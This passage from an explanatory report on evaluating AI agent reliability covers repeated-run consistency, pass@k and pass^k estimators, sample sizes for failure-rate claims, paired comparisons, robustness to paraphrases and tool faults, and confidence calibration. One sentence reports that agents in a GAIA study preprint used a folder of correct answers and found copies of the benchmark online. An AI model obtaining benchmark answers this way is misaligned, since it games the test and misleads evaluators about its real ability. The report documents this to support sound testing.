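Raj and colleagues propose giving more weight to differences late in a run, because an agent can reasonably explore at the start but should have settled on a plan by the end. The Django example is a reason for caution, since the difference that preceded the failure came at the very beginning. It also shows how coarse these measures can be, because both runs began with the same type of action, a command-line search, and differed only in where they searched. Raj and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call for measures that include the content of each command.

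Costs also vary between runs, and the usual measure of this is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If four runs cost 2p each and a fifth costs 12p, the mean and standard deviation are both 4p, so the coefficient is 1. Rabanser and colleagues convert the coefficient to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula exp(−coefficient), which gives 0.37 here. A manager may find it more useful to know that one run in five cost six times as much as the others.

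### Measuring repeated success

If a task succeeds with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is pass^k = p^k. The tester calculates both figures for each task, then averages each one across the tasks.

The retailer's two refund assistants show why this matters. One fails only on gift-card orders, and the other fails at random.

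| Measure | Gift-card assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The gift-card assistant always handles the same nine tenths of requests correctly, so its pass^8, the chance of handling the same request correctly eight times, is 90%. The erratic assistant's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. For eight different requests picked at random, both assistants have about a 43% chance of handling all of them correctly, because each request has a 10% chance of being a gift-card order, which the gift-card assistant gets wrong. The pass^k metric is therefore most informative when the same request recurs, as when many customers ask for the same thing or a job runs every night.

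The last row of the table is outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. For each task, it equals (2p − 1)^2, where p is the probability of success. It is 1 if the task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. A system that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside the success rate.

In practice p is unknown, and calculating these measures from the observed success rate gives the wrong answer on average. A task that succeeds half the time has a true outcome consistency of 0, but in five runs it can't succeed exactly two and a half times. Two or three successes score 0.04, and more lopsided results score 0.36 or 1, so the expected score is 0.2. For any task, the expected score with five runs is 0.2 + 0.8 × the true value. Rabanser and colleagues use this uncorrected formula with five runs, so their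 scores are somewhat too high on average. The error does not change the expected ranking of the agents, because it follows the same formula for all of them. A reader can correct for it on average by subtracting 0.2 from a score and dividing by 0.8.

Testers make a similar error when they estimate pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power k. The same task has a 3.1% chance of succeeding five times in a row. A tester who runs it five times and takes the fifth power of the observed rate will get an estimate of 11% on average, because lucky results raise the estimate by more than unlucky ones lower it.

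Bjarnason and colleagues set out estimators that avoid this bias. If a task succeeds in c of m runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

To estimate pass^k, the tester calculates the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded. For pass@k, the tester calculates the share with at least one success. With eight successes in ten runs, there are 120 groups of three, and 56 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 is 46.7%, whereas cubing the 80% success rate would give 51.2%. Every group of three contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. The method needs at least k runs of each task.

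Another mistake is to average the success rate over all tasks first and then raise that average to the kth power, which usually makes the answer too low. It would give the gift-card assistant a pass^8 of 43% instead of 90%.

### What repeated runs have found

Bjarnason and colleagues ran one of the largest repeatability studies of agents, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problions on which automated tests decide whether a repair works. They tested three models in two agent programs at two temperature settings, and ran the whole set ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The improvements of two or three points that developers often announce after a single run per task could therefore be due to chance.

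Results on individual tasks vary much more than the overall score. In one of the two programs, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, and its ten scores ranged only from 31.6% to 37.0%. But its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, a difference of 37.4 percentage points, so five attempts would typically include both successes and failures on 37.4% of tasks. These reversals largely cancel out over 500 tasks, but someone who cared about one particular repair would notice them much more.

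The study also found that runs typically diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. The researchers argue that small early differences grow into different strategies and that longer tasks will therefore vary more, though they did not test this prediction. The Django case fits their account, but early divergence can't fully explain failure, because pairs of runs that both succeed also typically diverge early.

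The pattern also appears outside programming. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that a GPT-5 agent completed about 78% of desktop tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton covered more models with fewer runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ran each task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct final state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

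Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They were better at repeating the mix of actions than the order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Costs varied considerably, especially on GAIA, where agents encounter changing web content. For most models, costs also became less predictable as the questions got harder. Agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, possibly because it offers a narrower choice of actions. Because the study used 26 tasks and one agent program per benchmark, it is better evidence of a general problem than of small differences between models.

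A professional task may have several defensible answers, which makes variation harder to judge. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested six models on a job that a junior data analyst might do. The models had to write code to combine 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada, calculate how often departments reappointed people, and estimate how that rate was related to the total number of appointments. The study ran each combination of model, temperature and instruction style ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

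The data and instructions were the same each time, but some attempts found that the reappointment rate rose with the number of appointments and others found that it fell. Most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as in the human analysis used for comparison, but a few could have led a reader to report a real effect. The differences arose mostly while the models were preparing the data, because the instructions didn't specify how to sort records, how to treat missing values or which records to include. Human analysts differ in this way too. Cui and Alexander cite a project in which 29 teams used the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

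The models in that study wrote their code in one go and could not inspect the results and revise it. Liu asked newer agents whether simulated financial data contained a pattern that would help to forecast returns, and let them run code and try different forecasting models before answering. Three commercial agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, each analysed the same datasets three times. An agent's three verdicts all agreed for 70% to 85% of datasets, depending on the agent and on whether there was a real pattern. There were only 20 datasets with a pattern and 20 without, so these figures have a wide margin of error, but a client who commissioned one analysis would have had no sign that a second might contradict it.

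### When variation is harmless or useful

Differences in wording are harmless if the content stays the same, and differences in the order of steps are harmless if any order is acceptable. An auditor who must confirm that the assistant verified each customer before paying would object to a changed order, though the customer probably wouldn't notice.

Variation between runs is useful when someone can recognise a good result, as a programmer can with automated tests. DeepSWE-preview solved about 50% more problems with five attempts than with one. Without the tests, the programmer would have no way to choose between the five proposed fixes. Retrying is also unsuitable for actions that are hard to reverse, since an assistant that retries a payment may pay twice.

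For data analysis, Cui and Alexander recommend running the same job several times and looking at the spread of results. If the conclusion changes with the treatment of missing values, the analyst learns something about the data that a single run would not have shown.

A retailer could similarly use disagreement as a warning. Before any money moves, it could ask the assistant for each decision three times and send the case to a clerk unless all three answers agree. If the erratic assistant's errors are independent and each request has only two possible answers, about 27% of requests would go to the clerk, and one in a thousand would get three matching wrong answers and miss review. The check would not catch the gift-card assistant's errors, because that assistant gives the same wrong answer all three times.

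## How many runs a reliability claim needs

An assistant that passes every test run may still fail in use, because the test may have had too few runs to include a failure. The number of runs limits how small a failure rate a tester can rule out. The number of different tasks those runs cover also matters.

### What a test without failures can support

Suppose the retailer tests its refund assistant on 300 random requests from last quarter and finds no failures. If the assistant fails with probability p on each request, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. At a failure rate of 2%, that chance is 0.2%, so the true rate is very probably lower. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance is 22%, so the retailer can't rule that rate out.

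By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound, and for n runs it satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The retailer's 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and a claim of 99.9% success takes about 3,000 clean runs.

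Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a drug trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety evidence, notes that it also applies to subgroups. If 30 of the retailer's 300 requests were in Spanish, the test supports only a claim that under 10% of Spanish speakers' requests end in a wrong refund. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the retailer's checks catch only half of all wrong refunds, 300 runs with none detected support a claim of under 2%.

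Each failure the tester observes raises the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, calculates how many runs are needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. With no failures, 45 runs are enough. One failure raises the number to 77, ten to 306 and fifty to 1,202. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the upper bound on the failure rate falls below 5% gives several chances to pass and lowers the real confidence below 90%.

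A reported zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs. If a developer rounds to whole percentages, "0%" could mean four failures in 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' documents and found that the developers counted different things. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly as n in the rule of three.

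### Variation between tasks and between runs

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Say the retailer picks 20 requests and runs each one 15 times, which also makes 300 runs. With the gift-card assistant, there is a 12% chance (0.9^20) that none of the 20 requests involves a gift card. All 300 runs would then succeed, and the retailer would conclude that the failure rate is under 1% when it is 10%. With 300 different requests, the chance of missing gift cards is almost zero.

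Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, deal with this by treating a test as two successive draws. First, the tester draws a task from all the tasks the system might face, and this task has its own probability of success, ρ. Then each run of the task succeeds or fails with that probability. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

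(τ² + s²/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks, and s² is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), the variance between runs of the same task. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which measures how far the result typically falls from the true average. More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

The retailer's two assistants are the extreme cases. For the gift-card assistant, τ² is 0.09 and s² is 0, so 20 requests give a standard error of 6.7 percentage points however many times the retailer repeats them. For the erratic assistant, τ² is 0 and s² is 0.09, so its 300 runs give a standard error of 1.7 points.

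Most systems are somewhere in between. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ran each 20 times. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave the same average but a standard error of only 2.5 points.

A tester can calculate the correct figure without estimating τ² and s² separately. The standard error clustered by task, which Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for any results that come in related groups, is

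SE = √(sum over tasks of D²) / n

where n is the total number of runs and D is the sum, over one task's runs, of each score minus the overall average. If the runs of a task tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 professional tasks with eight runs each, respects the same structure by resampling. Its developers drew 480 tasks at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the score depended on the choice of tasks.

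Which standard error to report depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty in a benchmark accuracy estimate comes only from variation between runs, so testers can make it as small as they like by adding runs. An estimate of generalized accuracy also has uncertainty from the choice of questions, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. A retailer nearly always needs to know generalized accuracy, since next month's customers will send different requests from those in the test.

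### Scores of 0% and 100%

The usual standard error for a single task is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed success rate and N is the number of runs. If all five runs succeed, this formula gives zero, as if the task could never fail. But a task that succeeds 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing five runs out of five. Milletarì and Kundu warn about the same problem in estimates of pass@k and pass^k.

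Whole tests have this problem too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows error bars that shrink to zero on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. In the paper's simulations, the standard method also understated the uncertainty at less extreme scores. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests.

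They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 20 successes in 20 independent runs, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. If the 20 tasks each had several runs and all of them succeeded, the clustered standard error is also zero. A cautious tester can then count one run per task and apply the bound for 20 clean runs, which leaves room for a failure rate of about 14%.

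### When to add tasks and when to add runs

For a fixed number of runs, the average success rate is most precise when every run uses a different task. Repeating tasks makes sense when new ones are expensive, for example because an expert has to establish the right answer. If preparing a task costs c times as much as running it once, the most economical number of runs per task is

N = √(c × s²/τ²)

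In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly across questions, s² is twice τ². With that ratio, if a verified refund case costs £10 to prepare and 40p to run, c is 25 and N is about 7. Returns diminish quickly after that. In the same example, going from one run per question to four halves the variance, but even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

The best balance between adding questions and adding runs depends on the kind of task. Keller and colleagues compared two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%, one of word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Extra questions are therefore relatively more useful for the table problems, and extra runs for the logic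 problems. A tester needs at least two runs per task to separate variation between runs from variation between tasks, and more to estimate pass^k or find out which tasks fail intermittently.

Different tasks may not be independent either. A hundred refund requests based on ten policy clauses are less informative than a hundred based on a hundred clauses, because a misunderstood clause affects every request that depends on it. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks from each source (here, a clause) and r is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks.

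*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on school maths problems built from templates, with several variants of each. With 100 problems from 100 templates, scores typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to another. With ten variants of each of ten templates, they varied by 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the right score only 51% of the time. The correlation between variants of the same template was 0.74, so by the formula, the 100 problems were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The formula still underestimated the increase in variation until Qiu allowed for the limited supply of templates.

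Sources matter less in software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a typical correlation of under 0.04 between repairs to the same project, and 40 repairs from two projects gave about as much information as 26 picked at random. The results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict this closely for a typical new one. A retailer could use results from its old assistant to plan the test of a new one. Planning ahead is particularly useful when there are few sources, because clustered standard errors are unreliable with only a handful of clusters.

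### Comparing two versions

Suppose a new version of the assistant may have reduced the success rate from 80% to 77%. The retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If each version handles its own random sample of requests, with one run per request, the number of runs per version is

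n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these success rates, n is 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 runs per version. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many runs.

Giving both versions the same requests reduces this number, because the difficulty of the requests is then the same for both. McNemar's test ignores the requests on which the versions have the same result. It uses b, the number that only the new version gets right, and c, the number that only the old version gets right:

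χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If d is the share of requests on which the two versions' results differ, the number of requests needed to detect a 3-point fall is about 7.85 × (d − 0.03²) / 0.03². When the results differ on 10% of requests, the retailer needs about 860 requests. Each version handles all 860, so the comparison takes about 1,700 runs instead of 5,900. If the old version alone succeeds on 56 of the 860 requests and the new version alone on 30, χ² is 26²/86, or 7.9, and the fall is significant. When the results differ on 20% of requests, the retailer needs about 1,700 requests. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would differ on about 34% of requests, and pairing would save nothing.

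The test is also useful for reading leaderboards. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved five more of the 555 tasks than Claude Opus 5. The evidence for Gemini would be strongest if it had solved every task Claude solved, plus five more. Even then, if each of those five tasks had been equally likely to favour either model, all five would favour the same model 6% of the time. A five-task lead therefore can't be significant at the 5% level with one run per task. The benchmark's developers ran two more rounds to check whether the order would hold.

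With several runs per task, the tester has to decide what counts as a change. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied McNemar's test to computer-use agents, counting a task as solved only if all three runs succeeded. When they clarified the instructions, the model Kimi had a net gain of nine tasks, which was not significant. But the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also counts smaller changes such as from one success to two, did find a significant improvement. McNemar's test is better if only complete consistency is useful, and Wilcoxon's is better for detecting gradual progress.

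Extra runs help more in paired comparisons, where two systems answer the same questions, than in measuring a single system. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed millions of answers and found that in paired comparisons, variation between runs usually exceeds variation between questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

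Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes through the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified are needed to compare two agents. At the typical level of variation they measured, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Their calculation accounts only for variation between passes, so it supports a claim about those 500 repairs, not about repairs in general.

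A model's average success rate can also improve significantly while the model gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 banking support tasks. Its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops were probably due to chance, but a bank would still want to check those tasks before switching to the new version, particularly if they involved payments.

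*evalci* (2026), a standalone library for comparing language-model test results, already implements these calculations. According to its documentation, every routine it contains is decades old.

### Testing where failures would be severe

These bounds apply only to the configuration the retailer tested and the population of requests it sampled from. If last quarter's records contain no orders from a newly opened Spanish branch, more runs on those records will not show how the assistant handles such orders. The retailer can correct the mix of test requests after launch by sampling live work, but before launch it has to judge how closely old requests resemble future ones.

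A random sample may also include very few of the cases that matter most. If refunds over £500 make up 2% of requests, a test of 600 random requests will contain about 12 of them. An assistant that gets 4% of these refunds wrong would have a 61% chance of getting all 12 right. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend starting with representative conditions and then concentrating tests where failures are more likely or more severe. Engineers call this accelerated testing. For an agent, it can mean feeding in faulty data or making a tool time out.

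The tester must then reweight the results, because the test no longer has the same mix as the real work. Suppose the retailer tests 300 large refunds and finds 12 errors, then tests 300 ordinary ones and finds three. The raw failure rate is 15 in 600, or 2.5%. Weighting each group by its share of real requests gives

0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.06%

This estimate of the overall rate is somewhat less precise than one from 600 random requests, because only half the runs cover the ordinary refunds that make up nearly all the work. But the retailer learns much more about large refunds.

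In Qiu's software-repair data, choosing projects with equal probability, regardless of how many repairs each contained, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. Reweighting by difficulty removed most of this error. But weights can't correct for a group that the test left out entirely, and they require the tester to know how common each group is. If the retailer deliberately makes the payment database time out, it can measure how often the assistant then pays twice, but it needs the database's timeout records to work out how often customers will be paid twice.

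## Changing the conditions and checking the system's confidence

A system that gives the same answer every time a test is repeated can still fail when a customer makes a typo or a database changes its date format. In a robustness test, the tester looks for such failures by changing one condition at a time and comparing the results with the original ones. No system will pass every variation, so the tester also needs to know whether the system's stated confidence helps predict its failures and how much damage those failures do.

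### Altering the requests, the data and the tools

The tester first runs every task under normal conditions to get a baseline success rate, then runs the same tasks with reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task. Their main results come from a "naturalistic" style, which imitates the typing errors, abbreviations and missing words of real messages. In the airline tasks, they also instructed the simulated customer to keep using this style for the rest of the conversation.

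Next, the tester restores the original wording and changes the data format. In one airline example, a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", a departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the whole record is wrapped in an extra layer of labels. The information is the same, so the agent should handle it the same way.

Finally, the tester makes the tools fail. Rabanser and colleagues set a 20% chance of a fault each time an agent used a tool. Timeouts made up 30% of these faults and internal server errors 25%. Most of the others were network failures or rate limits, where a service refuses a request because it has received too many.

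The fault rate λ applies to each call, so tasks with more calls are more likely to encounter a fault. A task with n calls encounters at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − λ)^n. When λ is 20%, that probability is 36% for two calls and 89% for ten. To compare two versions of a system fairly, the tester can reuse the random seeds that determine where faults occur, so that both versions face matching faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses this method.

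For each kind of change, Rabanser and colleagues calculate

robustness = min(success rate with the change / baseline success rate, 1)

If the refund assistant handles 90% of the original requests correctly and 81% of the paraphrases, its robustness to paraphrase is 0.90.

The agents in their study tolerated faults and format changes much better than paraphrasing. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the set of web-research questions, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 under faults, and the other scored 0.62. Every agent scored at least 0.91 with altered formats. With paraphrases, scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82.

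Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks when the wording changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm, while an agent on the open web may start a completely different search. A refund assistant with a few tools is closer to the airline case.

An agent that can look up the answers will also seem robust to changes in how a question is worded. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that in the study's preprint, agents tested on GAIA had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and some found copies of the benchmark online. The team blocked access to both before producing the final results.

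### Faults that a retry can't fix

The high fault scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the agents may have seen few of the injected faults. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the program injects a fault into 20% of calls, then retries each failed call up to three times before returning anything to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so the agent would see a fault on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with ten calls, the agent would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one fault, compared with 89% without the retries.

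Retrying also works only for temporary faults. *ReliabilityBench* distinguishes a brief rate limit, which clears after a wait, from a suspended account, which doesn't.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents with faults based on problems that people had reported in practice. They analysed 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects that connect agents to outside tools. In the mix of faults they drew from these reports, 91% were permanent, meaning that the tool keeps failing until somebody repairs it. They injected the faults into 25 tasks, using two openly available models and three agent programs. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

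The agents still finished about 93% of the runs with faults, so a retailer that monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. People are more likely to report a lasting fault than a brief one, so the size of the fall is not an estimate of what happens on an ordinary day. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe their mix of faults as a stress test.

Some runs scored well on the task even though the agent used its tools poorly. In one, the agent did a series of unit conversions from memory instead of calling the conversion tool. The language model that graded the run gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Such runs also occurred without faults, but they made up a larger share of the total credit when there were faults. A refund assistant could similarly quote a plausible amount without looking up the order, so the tester should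 check the trajectory as well as the answer.

The three agent programs also lost different amounts of accuracy, although Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Rabanser and colleagues used one program for each benchmark, so their fault scores partly reflect how those two programs handle errors.

Faults without an error message are harder to deal with. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) rates an explicit tool error as easy to diagnose and a call that reaches the wrong tool as hard. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* includes a separate test in which a tool returns a wrong but plausible result. The retailer could try this by having its database report that a £14 order cost £140. The assistant can catch the error only if it compares the figure with another record, such as the customer's receipt.

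### What the ratio hides

A robustness ratio hides the baseline success rate, so a system that usually fails can look robust. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a success rate of 20.5% on the airline tasks and an overall robustness of 0.98 for this 2024 model. The university's *GPT-5.5* page lists a success rate of 79.5% and a robustness of 0.97 for the much newer model.

Capping the ratio at 1 hides improvements. If paraphrasing raises the refund assistant's success rate from 70% to 77%, the score is 1, the same as if nothing had changed. The retailer would want to know this, because something in the original wording may be causing failures. The cap also pulls the average score below 1 for a system that the change doesn't affect, because chance moves the second success rate up about as often as down, and the cap discards only the upward moves. Publishing both success rates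 alongside the ratio avoids these problems.

The ratio's most serious weakness is that new failures can cancel out new successes. Suppose the assistant handles 900 of 1,000 requests correctly, and rewording the requests causes 50 new failures and corrects 50 old ones. Accuracy stays at 90%, so the ratio is exactly 1, even though 100 customers get a different outcome.

Small changes in wording can change many individual answers with little effect on average accuracy. *perturber* (2026), a library of small text edits, includes one that swaps easily confused words. On a set of multiple-choice questions, this edit barely changed any model's average accuracy, but it changed about fifty answers for each model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that paraphrasing typically moved average accuracy by no more than 5%, while individual answers changed much more. *Stability-Aware Prompt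 Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compared instructions for extracting information from medical records. Among instructions that were about equally accurate, it found that rewording some changed far more answers than rewording others.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) proposes two measures in which gains and losses don't cancel out. For each question, Δ is the success rate after the conditions change minus the success rate before. Instability is the average of |Δ|, which ignores whether the success rate rose or fell. Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the 10% of questions whose success rate fell most. If one question improves by 40 percentage points, another falls by 40 and two stay the same, the average change is 0 but the instability is 20 percentage points.

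One study tested eight models by placing about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the average accuracy of Mistral Large 3 fell by only 3.0 points, but its instability was 11.3 points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 53.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 was steadier. Its average accuracy rose by 0.6 points, its instability was 4.9 points, and its worst-affected tenth of questions lost 12.2 points on average. Made-up words are an artificial test, but in a further experiment with GPT-5.4, random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions also caused instability. A refund assistant often has to handle irrelevant text too, such as a long email thread in which only one line matters.

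The affected questions differed from model to model. On one benchmark, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a retailer that switches models can't reuse its list of fragile requests. Questions that a model already answered inconsistently tended to change somewhat more, but the inconsistency did not predict whether the change would help or hurt.

Anyone who counts changed answers has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. If each run of a request independently has a 90% chance of success, two runs will have different outcomes 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If 18% of outcomes also change after a paraphrase, the new wording has probably had no effect. The tester should run the original wording at least twice and compare how often outcomes change between those runs with how often they change after the paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues made a similar correction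 by asking each question 20 times without the extra text, estimating how much instability would appear by chance, and subtracting it.

### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

A paraphrase test is fair only if both wordings have the same right answer. "My parcel never arrived" and "my parcel is late" may fall under different refund rules, so an assistant that treats them differently could be right both times.

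A paraphrase can also make the task easier. Rabanser and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the original information when paraphrasing, and they removed outputs shorter than ten characters, but they don't describe a separate check that the meaning stayed the same. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published paraphrase of it mentions both France and Paris, so the agent can skip two steps. Paraphrases that make the task easier could hide an agent's sensitivity to wording.

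To check a paraphrase, the tester can list the facts in the original request that determine the answer, such as the order number, the problem, the date and what the customer wants. A colleague who has not seen the original then does the same for the paraphrase. If the two lists differ, the tester rewrites or discards the paraphrase. For a large test, a language model can do the first round of checking while people review a sample.

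Testers should check the paraphrases for faults before anyone runs the system. Otherwise they may check only the paraphrases that caused failures, which would make the system seem more robust than it is.

Some edits, such as doubling a space, hardly need checking because they don't change what the customer means. *perturber* includes cases in which a doubled space changed a model's answer.

### Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

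Some failures will get through any amount of testing, but they are easier to manage if the system's confidence is low when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measured confidence by asking each agent to rate its own from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They chose this method because developers who rent the leading models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities.

Three measures compare these ratings with the results. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from the actual success rate. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculates

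calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |success rate − average confidence|)

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every success is paired with every failure, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

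The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a lower score is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better for all three of their measures.

Suppose two refund assistants each make the same ten decisions, of which eight are right.

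| Decisions | Outcome | Assistant A's confidence | Assistant B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | right | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | wrong | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | wrong | 80% | 30% |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify which two decisions are wrong. Assistant B has a calibration error of 0.11, so a manager who looked only at calibration would choose Assistant A. Assistant B is more useful, because its AUROC is 0.94 and its Brier score is lower, at 0.083 compared with 0.16 for Assistant A.

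Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, have become better calibrated, but their discrimination has improved less evenly. On GAIA, it has mostly stagnated and has worsened in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on Princeton University's GAIA page answered 79.2% of questions correctly but had the lowest AUROC of all 15 agents, at 0.57.

Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page gives that model a calibration score of 0.73 and an AUROC of 0.57, while GPT-5.5 has a calibration score of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.72. These figures are rough because they come from only 26 tasks.

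Errors in the answer key can make a system look overconfident, because confident, correct answers get marked wrong. The 24 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out had faults such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. Princeton University's pages for *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* give a calibration score of 0.68 on all 50 tasks and 0.81 on the 26 sound tasks. A retailer should therefore check its own answer key before concluding that its assistant is overconfident.

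### Sending uncertain cases to a person

The assistant handles a request alone if its confidence rating is at or above a set level, called the confidence threshold, and otherwise passes the request to a clerk. Coverage is the share of requests that the assistant handles alone.

With a threshold of 90%, Assistant B handles six of the ten requests and makes no mistakes. With a threshold of 60%, it handles nine and gets one wrong, an error rate of 11%. With no threshold, it handles all ten and gets two wrong. Setting a threshold doesn't help with Assistant A, which either handles everything with a 20% error rate or passes everything to the clerk.

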